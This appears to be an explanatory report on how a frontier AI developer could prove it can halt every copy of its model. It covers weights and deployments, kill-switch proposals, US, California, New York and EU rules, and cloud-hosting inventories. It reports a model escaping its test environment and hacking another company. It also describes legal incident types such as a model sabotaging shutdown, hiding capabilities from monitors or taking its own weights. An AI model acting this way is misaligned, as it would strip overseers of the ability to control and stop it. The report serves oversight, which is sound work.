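# How a frontier AI developer can show that it could halt every copy of its model

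## What has to be stopped, and what would count as proof

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most advanced AI models. In 2026, politicians in the United States began to ask whether such a company could shut down one of its models in an emergency, and how anyone outside the company could be sure of it. A model is stored as files, and copies of those files can be in many places at once, so a company that wants to stop the model has to deal with all of them.

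### Files, copies and deployments

A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, where each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without training it again.

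Weights alone are not enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what a person needs to run a language model on any input: the complete weights, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbered pieces), a full account of the model's architecture, and working code. These parts can be distributed separately. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that a developer may publish the code for running a model and keep the weights closed. For a shutdown, the weights matter most, since a skilled engineer can often write or reconstruct the rest.

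A copy is one stored set of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is running it. A deployment is a place or service where someone has set up a copy to run, such as a cloud region or a customer's server. Inference means running the model to produce output. Halting a model means ending all inference on the copies in question and preventing anyone from restarting inference on them. A halt may leave the files intact, whereas erasure destroys a copy so that nobody can run it again.

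People can also make derived models from an existing model by training it further, compressing it, merging it with another, or training a new model on its outputs. A derived model can keep much of the original's ability, but its weights differ, so a search for the original files will miss it.

A model is also different from the product that carries its name or its maker's brand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts GPT-5, a model, with ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. OpenAI could close ChatGPT to the public and still have GPT-5 running for business customers or its own staff.

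### The path of one request

Suppose a lawyer types a question into a chat application. The application sends the text to the developer's servers, along with a credential that identifies the account. (A business would more likely send requests from its own software through an application programming interface, or API.) Software on the servers checks the credential and may screen the text for forbidden content. A router then passes the request to a group of machines with spare capacity. Large services keep many copies of the model loaded because each group can handle only so many requests at a time.

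The tokenizer on those machines converts the question into numbers. The chips use these numbers and the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The answer then goes back to the lawyer by the same route.

Somebody can interrupt this at several points, with different results.

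| Point on the path | What a stop involves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The operator disables one user's credential | All other users, and every running copy |
| Interface | The operator closes the application or API to customers | Use by the developer's own staff and software |
| Router | The operator stops sending requests to a region | Copies in other regions |
| Running program | The operator ends the program that performs inference | The files, and any software that restarts failed programs |
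| Machine | The operator cuts the power | The files on disk, and machines elsewhere |
| Stored files | The operator locks or erases them | Copies stored anywhere else, including backups |

The table leaves out two complications. First, much of the work models do no longer begins with a person waiting for an answer. AI agents are programs that pursue a set goal over long periods, and an agent working inside the developer's own network will keep running after the last customer has lost access. Second, cutting a server's network connection while leaving its power on isolates the model without ending inference.

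The other complication is that the developer may not own the machines its model runs on. In partner hosting, a cloud company runs the model on its own machines and sells access, so its engineers hold the controls for most rows of the table. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level. They point out that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. A developer that relies on another company's engineers to stop its model needs evidence about those engineers as well as its own.

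### Three claims in one sentence

When a company's representative says "we can shut it down", the sentence may carry any or all of these claims:

- the developer can cut users off;
- the developer can end inference;
- no runnable copy exists outside the developer's control.

Cutting users off is the easiest to check. A regulator can open an account, send a request, have the developer revoke access, and send the request again. But an error message the second time shows only that access through that interface is blocked. Copies of the model may still be serving staff, agents or another partner's customers.

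To check that inference has ended, somebody has to see which programs the machines are running, what the chips are doing, and whether anything restarts. That requires access to the machines and a complete list of them. With both, whether inference has ended is an ordinary question of fact, because each machine either is or is not running the model at a given moment.

No number of empty disks can prove that there are no outside copies, though finding a single copy would disprove it. Suppose one stray copy is equally likely to be in any of N places, and an inspector thoroughly searches n of them. The chance of missing the copy is 1 − n/N, so an inspector who searches 900 of 1,000 places would miss it one time in ten. A developer can document n, but nobody can supply N, because it includes private computers, forgotten backups and data centres in other countries. Assuming that every place is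 equally likely also favours the developer, since a thief would choose a place where inspectors are unlikely to look.

Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so a thief can take the model without anything going missing. A copy that nobody is running sends no traffic and uses no chips, so monitoring computing power will not find it. Developers also put some copies outside their own control by publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the benefits of published weights that people can run models on their own premises, including where there is no reliable internet connection. A shutdown command sent over the internet cannot reach a machine that is offline.

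In place of direct proof, a developer can offer indirect evidence about how many copies it made, where they went and who could have duplicated them. A regulator may conclude from this evidence that an outside copy is unlikely. The strength of that conclusion depends on how good the records are and how far back they go.

### What people mean by a kill switch

In September 2026 the phrase "kill switch" spread through the American debate on AI, though people used it to mean very different things. An Anthropic researcher had resigned citing existential risk, the company's chief executive had called for slower progress, and Congress was considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

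For the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall put that question to several specialists. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, started with cutting the servers' power or network connection. He called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but said a global one would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested a signal that every data-centre chip must receive each minute to keep working. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought the metaphor of a single switch was itself the problem.

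Company practice was just as mixed. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) includes under that heading an OpenAI procedure in which responders pause an AI agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It also includes Anthropic's automated monitoring for sabotage and a Salesforce product, Agent Kill Switch, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It also quotes President Trump, who imagined "a little gear", and describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that will not run without a valid licence.

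Most of these measures are modest compared with the three claims. The Salesforce product withdraws access. OpenAI's pause stops particular activity by particular agents but leaves the model available to everyone else. Monitoring stops activity only when somebody acts on it. Unplugging a server ends inference on that server. Only the chip proposals would affect a copy held by a stranger, and only if the stranger had no other chips to run it on, which is why the think tank wants chip-producing countries to coordinate.

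An older use of "kill switch" has even less to do with halting every copy of a model. Fortune (2024) reported that AI companies at a summit in Seoul had agreed to a "so-called kill switch", meaning a policy of halting development of the most advanced models past certain risk thresholds. A company could fully keep that promise while every existing copy of its models kept running.

Feldgoise and colleagues define a kill switch carefully but broadly, as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that an organisation believes are contributing to a harmful event. Their examples range from blocking one internet address to disconnecting an entire data centre. A developer that could only block one address could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that it has a kill switch. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left dangerously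 unclear who would trigger such a mechanism, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

The proposals California is considering include an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent third parties inside the companies to verify their safety work, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). CBS News reports in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* that the order does not yet require a shutoff. Jason Goldman, one of the advisers, said that two of the hardest problems in the field are who should check what a lab says about its own safety and whether anyone can dependably switch a model off.

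### Could halt, and did halt

Evidence that a developer could halt a model is different from evidence that it did. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 happened on a specific date, and people outside the company could notice it. A claim that a developer could halt a model is about a future day, when the staff on duty, the number of copies and the reason for stopping may all be different.

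A past shutdown is evidence that a developer could halt its model again only to the extent that the conditions would be similar. If the developer took the model offline on a quiet weekday, with a week's notice and every partner cooperating, a regulator has learned only that it could do so under those conditions. That evidence weakens each time the developer adds a cloud region or partner, and the shutdown provides no evidence about copies that were not part of it.

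The ability to halt a model also depends on people. Nitzberg told Hall that someone has to decide when to order a shutdown, perhaps before all the information is in. Vermeer said that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. A regulator would not consider a developer capable of a shutdown if nobody were authorised to order one at three in the morning, even if the machinery worked perfectly. The developer's evidence should therefore cover who may give the order and how quickly that person can be reached, as well as the machinery.

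Financial auditors draw a related distinction between a control that is well designed and one that works in practice. A study guide from Varsity Tutors defines "operating effectiveness" as whether qualified staff applied a control consistently, and as designed, throughout the period under audit. An auditor checking invoice approvals has thousands of cases to sample. But a developer may have made an emergency halt of its AI model only once or never, so unless it stages a test, an auditor can examine only the design.

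### Grades of evidence

A policy document is the weakest evidence a developer can submit. It records what the company intends, who is supposed to act and in what order, but a company can write one without having any working controls. The document is still useful because a tester needs a written procedure to test against, and Kahana told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" in an emergency.

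An attestation, a formal statement to a regulator whose signer answers for its truth, is somewhat better. It adds no facts about the machines, but it gives a named person a reason to check the machines before signing. Much of what the public has heard so far is weaker evidence than an attestation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, reports a BBC interview in which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most AI labs have ways to pull the plug and that Anthropic has systems in place. Clark then raised the questions of whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party could verify it.

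Internal records are stronger evidence, particularly those that staff or software made during ordinary work, before anyone knew a regulator would ask. They include access logs, lists of running machines, and the custody record, which shows where each copy of the weights is, who can access it, and every time someone moved or duplicated it. But the developer keeps these records, so an employee can alter them, and they omit any copy made by a route that nobody was logging.

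In a test, the developer performs a halt instead of only describing one. This can reveal unexpected failures that a policy document cannot, such as servers in one region that keep answering requests or a program that restarts by itself. But a developer that runs the test alone also chooses the day, which copies to test, what counts as success, and which results to pass on.

The strongest evidence is a test that an outsider runs or watches. An observer who watches a demonstration prepared by the developer learns less than one who chooses the time and region without warning, inspects the machines directly, and returns the next day to check whether anything has restarted. The evidence is also stronger if the observer is independent and has the right to publish a failure.

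Auditing practice supports roughly this order. According to Varsity Tutors, asking staff about a control is never enough on its own, so auditors also observe it, inspect documents and repeat the control themselves. The outsider's work doesn't replace the company's own. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' controls over their financial reporting, the auditor examines an assessment that management has already made. A developer would likewise have to say first which copies it can halt, and how, so that the outsider has a specific claim to test.

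The order holds best for cutting off users and ending inference, because a tester can see both happen. It holds only partly for copies outside the developer's control. An outsider who watches every machine on the developer's list stop learns nothing about a disk that is not on the list. For those copies, a custody record that is complete from the day training ended could be better evidence than even the most impressive demonstration.

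## What laws and bills ask a developer to show

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires a frontier developer to be able to halt its models. A bill in Congress would require this, California's governor has published recommendations that would go further, and the European Commission can already make a company take a model off the European market. A developer preparing evidence has to check each of these for what it must be able to do and what it must show, to whom and when, though the provisions on what to show are usually much less detailed.

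### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) gives two recent incidents as reasons for the bill. An OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Department of Commerce had resorted to an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

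The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference of the covered technology;
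- terminate user access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

This list includes cutting users off and ending inference. It has nothing on whether runnable copies exist outside the developer's control.

The bill does not define "shut down" and leaves its meaning to the Secretary's rule. Stopping inference is already on the list, so shutting down presumably means something more, perhaps preventing a restart or closing the systems around the model.

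When writing that rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme that would let a company slow the model, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Switching to an earlier version would complicate the evidence, because the company would have to show that one model had stopped while a very similar one, with its own weights but possibly on the same machines, kept running.

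The Secretary would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, but these are not due until 180 days after enactment. Companies could therefore be required to have this capability three months before the government publishes any standard for it.

### Proof comes after an order

Until the Secretary orders something, a covered company has two duties under the bill: to maintain the four capabilities, and to report any covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It does not have to file a description of its shutdown mechanism, test it, or have an officer sign a statement that it works. The proof duties begin with an emergency order, which would go as follows:

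1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary finds that there has been a covered incident and orders action in proportion to it.
2. The company carries out the order. As soon as practicable, it also preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the data that machines record about their own activity) and notifies operators and users as far as it can.
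3. The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
4. The Secretary verifies this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".
5. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must comply in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington up to 60 days after the order, by which time the model may have been offline for weeks.

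The confirmation in step 3 is an attestation, though the bill does not say who must sign it. Step 4 could produce much stronger evidence if a government inspector visits the machines. But the bill lets the Secretary choose among the methods, and a Secretary short of staff could choose telemetry alone. Telemetry comes from the developer's own systems and covers only the machines that send it. The bill also sets no deadline for the verification and requires no return visit, so a program that restarts a week after the inspection could go unnoticed.

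The duty to preserve the weights makes sense for investigators, who may need to run the model in isolation to find out what went wrong. It also means that a company can obey an order perfectly and still hold a complete, runnable copy. The company should expect to be asked where that copy is and who can load it, although the bill has no rules on this. (The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does deal with how companies store weights.)

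The Secretary could ask for proof before an incident, because the bill's powers to subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and investigate don't depend on one. The Secretary might also try to write a testing requirement into the rule, but the bill doesn't require either step.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the section, for example by lacking a required capability, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Twenty-five days at the higher rate would come to $500 million, the lowest annual revenue at which the bill covers a company. But to fine a company for lacking a capability, the Secretary would first have to discover that it is missing, and would have little evidence of that without routine filings or tests.

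Under one clause, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This helps with rehearsals, since a company that finds a fault in its shutdown system has a month to fix it without risking a fine. Read literally, though, the clause also applies in an emergency. If a company ordered to shut down its model missed one cloud region because of a software fault, and the model kept answering requests there for three weeks, the company could argue that it had never broken the law.

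Anything a company submits would stay out of public view, because the bill exempts nonpublic information from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. Details of a shutdown mechanism would help anyone who wanted to attack it, but keeping them secret would also prevent outside researchers from checking the government's conclusion.

### Which incidents would count

The Secretary's power to give an order depends on a "covered incident", which has to happen outside structured testing. The bill recognises four kinds:

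- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

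Three of these require no injury or damage, so the Secretary could act before anyone is harmed, but only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in the graduated scheme that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule.

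Neither of the sponsors' examples clearly fits the bill's definition of an incident. An ability to hack is not an incident, so the Secretary probably could not have used this bill to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the grounds that Lieu's office described. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so the company could argue that the exclusion for testing applied. The government would probably have the stronger argument, because the bill describes red-teaming (adversarial testing) as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company is no longer in that environment.

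### Who the bill covers

The bill's definition of a "covered entity" does not mention developing anything, although Lieu's office describes the bill as applying to developers. A company is covered if it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, makes that technology available to third parties "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices.

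A company that sells access to its own frontier model clearly meets these conditions if its revenue is high enough. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model may meet them too, which would be useful because its engineers may be the only people able to stop the copies on its machines. A large software company whose product relies on another firm's model could also qualify, but it could only cut off its own customers and couldn't stop the model's other copies from running.

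A company that only publishes open weights probably falls outside the definition. It might not operate the model for anyone. A download is neither a programmatic interface nor a hosted service, and it is hard to call it a "similar mechanism", because the recipient runs the model without the publisher. Free files also bring in little revenue. A lawyer could contest each point, but the publisher needs to win only one to fall outside the definition.

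A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells hosted access to it would be covered if it had enough revenue, and would then need the capability to shut down "such technology". The bill does not settle whether that phrase includes copies people have downloaded. If it does, the company cannot comply. If it means only the copies the company hosts, the company can comply while the model keeps running elsewhere. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, taking into account how companies make weights available, so a rule could include or exclude downloaded copies.

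Models that a developer uses only internally are another gap. The definition depends on whether a company makes the technology available to third parties, so it may not cover a developer's strongest unreleased model, running as an agent on the developer's own network, until the developer starts selling access to it.

An unchanged model could also fall below the $100 million threshold over time. Suppose the computing power behind a model would cost $150 million today. If cloud prices halve and the Secretary applies the new prices, the same computing power would cost $75 million, and the law would no longer cover the model.

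### California's shutdown proposals

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) two years before the bill in Congress. It would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown. The federal bill applies to products already on sale, whereas SB 1047 would have applied while the developer still had the only copies, when a custody record is easiest to start.

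SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, of a covered model "controlled by a developer", and of all derivatives under the developer's control. This definition is broader than the federal list in one respect, because it includes training and derived models, but it covers only models and derivatives that the developer controls. That limit made the duty possible to meet, since no developer can stop a copy on a stranger's computer. It also meant that a developer could have complied fully while published or stolen copies kept running.

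The bill would also have required yearly audits by an outside firm and a yearly compliance statement to the state's attorney general, signed by a senior officer. A developer would thus have had to produce some evidence about its shutdown capability every year, even without an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is in force. According to a California State Assembly summary, it requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it approaches specified high-risk situations. A published framework is a policy document, the weakest grade of evidence. But because the developer must comply with its framework, the state can hold it to any shutdown procedure it chooses to include.

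Newsom took up the kill switch again in September 2026, in an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed a state agency to advise on requiring a kill switch for frontier models. An independent organisation would check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. Under that wording, a developer would have to prove repeatedly that its switch works, starting before anyone needs to use it.

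Under recommendations released on 18 November, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

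"Demonstrate" could mean anything from a presentation to an unannounced test in a region that the inspector picks. A bill would have to say which copies the demonstration covers, how often it takes place and who watches. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they examine. The panel behind the recommendations therefore wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

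None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Even a bill that passed quickly would have to wait for independent verifiers, because the executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations applying for that role.

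### The FRONTIER Act and New York

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as Lieu and Moran's bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Its requirements would depend on the developer's size. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (The Ripon Advance, 2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments among the requirements, but does not list a shutdown capability.

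The two House bills would complement each other well. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability but no routine audits of it. The FRONTIER Act would require audits that need not cover shutdown capability, though an auditor might still examine a shutdown plan if the developer had put one in its risk-management framework.

Neither bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

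New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, reports that it requires large AI companies to register with the state, report on their safety plans and give notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that the state was also exploring kill switches, which the companies or the government might control. A separate New York City Council proposal provides for outside validation, so it is closer to California's approach than to the federal bill's.

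### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). The Act is the only instrument discussed here that already lets a government give such an order.

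For AI systems, the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If these definitions also apply to models, a company could withdraw a model by closing its European service and removing its download page. A recall would be far harder, and close to impossible for published weights.

Article 93 also applies only to the EU market. A company could withdraw a model from every customer in the EU and keep running it for Americans or for its own staff, so even full compliance with an Article 93 order would be poor evidence that the company could halt every copy. The article does not require a company to show in advance that it could carry out a recall. Other provisions let the Commission demand documents and access to a model, but their purpose is to check compliance and assess risks in general.

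The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, arguing that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US", according to a September report (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). A British switch would not stop copies in American data centres, where a British minister would most need it to work. This is a weaker argument against requiring companies to prove that they can stop the copies they run in Britain, and a Californian or European order would have the same limit on its reach.

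### An ability without evidence

The table sets out what each instrument would require a developer to do and to show.

| Instrument | Ability | Proof | Who is covered | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down | Confirmation and government verification, after an order | Companies offering costly models, with $500 million in revenue from them | Bill |
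| SB 1047 | Full shutdown of training, models and derivatives under the developer's control | Yearly audit and signed statement | Developers of covered models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California recommendations | Shut down models in an emergency | Demonstration and independent verification | Developers of large systems | Recommendations |
| California's transparency law | None specified | Published framework | Large frontier developers | In force |
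| FRONTIER Act | None among the reported requirements | Independent audits of other duties | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Bill |
| RAISE Act | None among the reported requirements | Safety plans and incident reports | Large AI companies working in New York | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall on request | None in advance | Providers of general-purpose models | In force |

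A law that requires only the ability to halt every copy relies on the developer to know whether it has that ability. Fines deter a company from knowingly going without a shutdown mechanism, but they do little when a company has forgotten a backup cluster or a partner's region and believes its mechanism works. Only a test or an accurate list of copies would reveal the mistake, and under the AI Kill Switch Act the first compulsory check could come during an emergency.

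Requiring evidence has drawbacks. Tests interrupt service to paying customers, inspectors need access to sensitive systems, and a badly designed requirement could produce a yearly certificate that covers only the copies that are easiest to halt. Signatories of the voluntary White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, who may do some of this checking without a statute if their work includes shutdown.

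For now, a legislator who wants to know whether a company can stop its models mostly has to ask the company. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. Constantin reports that it declined to hand over the incident logs.

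## Listing every place the model runs

A developer can halt only the deployments it knows about, so its evidence has to start with a list of them. This list is hard to make because a large developer sells the same model through several cloud providers, in dozens of regions, and other companies' staff do much of the setup.

### What an entry contains

The developer first has to decide what counts as one deployment. A practical rule is to give a separate entry in the list to anything that somebody could stop, or fail to stop, independently of the rest. Copies of the model in Ohio and Oregon can share an entry if one command stops them all, but Oregon needs its own if stopping the copies there takes a phone call to another company.

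Each entry then needs seven fields. The table fills them in for two invented deployments.

| Field | Service the developer runs | Service a cloud partner runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release 3, with the fingerprint of its weights | Release 3, same fingerprint |
| Operator | The developer's inference team | The partner |
| Location | One data centre in Ohio | Four regions, which the partner has named in writing |
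| Who can stop it | Either of two engineers on call | The partner's duty manager, at the developer's request |
| How | Close the router, end the programs, block restarts | The partner does the same on its own machines |
| How fast | 12 minutes, measured | Four hours, promised in the contract |
| Last tested | 14 October 2026; one machine restarted by itself | Never |

A fingerprint here is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so two deployments with the same fingerprint are running the same weights.

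A developer can easily understate the time in the speed field. The time should run from the order to halt until the last machine stops producing output, including any wait for the right engineer to log on. The entry should also separate measured times from promised ones, as the table does. "Never" in the last row is an acceptable answer at this stage, because the regulator can use it to decide where to test first.

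Backups and other stored files that nobody has set up to run belong in the custody record.

### The developer's own services and research

Public services are the easiest entries to find, because customers complain when they stop working. In mid-November, Anthropic (2026) listed nine on its status page. Six were its own, including the Claude chat application, the API and Claude for Government, and three were offered through cloud companies. A status page is a reasonable first draft of the inventory, but it lists products, and several products can depend on the same copies of the model. On 16 November, a single fault affected the chat application, the API and two other products, which suggests that they share infrastructure, and an engineer would have to determine whether they need one entry or four.

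Internal research use is harder to list. Staff run models to test them, generate training data and power agents that write code, and they can start a new deployment in minutes on whatever chips are available. These deployments produce no customer invoices, and they may include unreleased models and checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. Asking each team what it is running will miss some deployments. A better method is to have the system that releases the weights automatically add an entry to the list every time a person or program loads them.

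### Who holds the weights at a cloud company

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock has a dedicated "model deployment account" for each developer, and the developers cannot access these accounts. An account here is a walled-off part of the cloud with its own permissions. The copies of Claude that serve Bedrock's customers are therefore in an account that AWS controls and Anthropic cannot access.

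Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* gives the same account. It promises customers "zero operator access", meaning that Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines that run inference. This reassures a bank that doesn't want Anthropic reading its prompts, but it also means that Anthropic cannot check those machines itself and has to rely on AWS to confirm that inference has ended. Neither company's description covers whether Anthropic could disable the copies from outside, for example by withholding a decryption key, so a regulator would have to ask.

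AWS customers can also buy a similarly named product for which Anthropic runs the inference and AWS handles logins, permissions and billing, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains. The product's computing capacity is separate from that of Bedrock and Anthropic's direct API, and Anthropic tells customers that they can switch from one to another if one fails. If an engineer stopped only the Bedrock copies, customers might move their traffic to this product.

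The name also doesn't reliably show where the model runs. For workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic might run inference outside AWS. It warns that the underlying services can change without notice, so the location field needs a date.

Google Cloud likewise offers Claude in a "Google managed" and an "Anthropic managed" form. Google operates the first and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, sets its model retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's. A developer that crossed a model off its list when it left the developer's own API could therefore miss copies still running on Google Cloud. The Google managed catalogue still includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, two older models that Anthropic does not offer on Claude Platform on AWS.

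In its guide to partner models, Google Cloud promises not to share customers' prompts or the models' responses with third parties, but it does not state who holds the weights or whether a developer's engineers can enter the accounts. Google presumably has working copies, since it runs the service, but a developer should get Google's answers in writing before filling in the entry.

Microsoft's service, Foundry, includes both arrangements. A customer who picks a Claude model there may choose between "Hosted on Azure" (Microsoft's cloud) and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both options as services that Anthropic operates, and Microsoft agrees that Anthropic operates the inference even when it takes place in Azure. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, however, and they do not interact with anything OpenAI runs, such as ChatGPT or the OpenAI API. If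 OpenAI shut down all its own machines, the copies at Microsoft would keep running. OpenAI has at least one more outside host, AWS, which now sells GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

Only some of the cloud offerings for Claude appear on Anthropic's status page:

| Offering | Who operates it | On the status page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
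| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | No |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes |

The page leaves out the two deployments that Anthropic doesn't run. That makes sense for a page about Anthropic's own outages, but an inventory based on it would miss the ones Anthropic is least able to stop.

Even when it is clear who operates the model, only the cloud company can say how many places hold the weights. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 33 regions from which customers can use that model on Bedrock. AWS offers to keep a request within the region it came from only in Northern Virginia. It may send requests from the other 32 regions elsewhere, in some cases anywhere in the world. The weights could therefore be in far fewer than 33 regions, and the developer needs AWS to name them.

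### Resellers, fine-tuned versions and closed systems

Gateways are companies that give customers one connection to models running on many hosts. LLM Gateway's *Azure Anthropic Provider* offers Claude models through Microsoft Foundry, and its *Vertex AI (Anthropic) Provider* offers them through Google Cloud. A gateway doesn't need to hold any weights, but it belongs on the list as a route, with the name of every host behind it, because its customers may not know which host runs the model they are using and the host may see only the gateway.

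The developer also needs to account for resellers. Anthropic forbids certain resellers to sell its products, and according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, customers billed through one of them cannot enable Claude. This restriction limits who may sell access, but it doesn't identify the customers of the resellers Anthropic permits.

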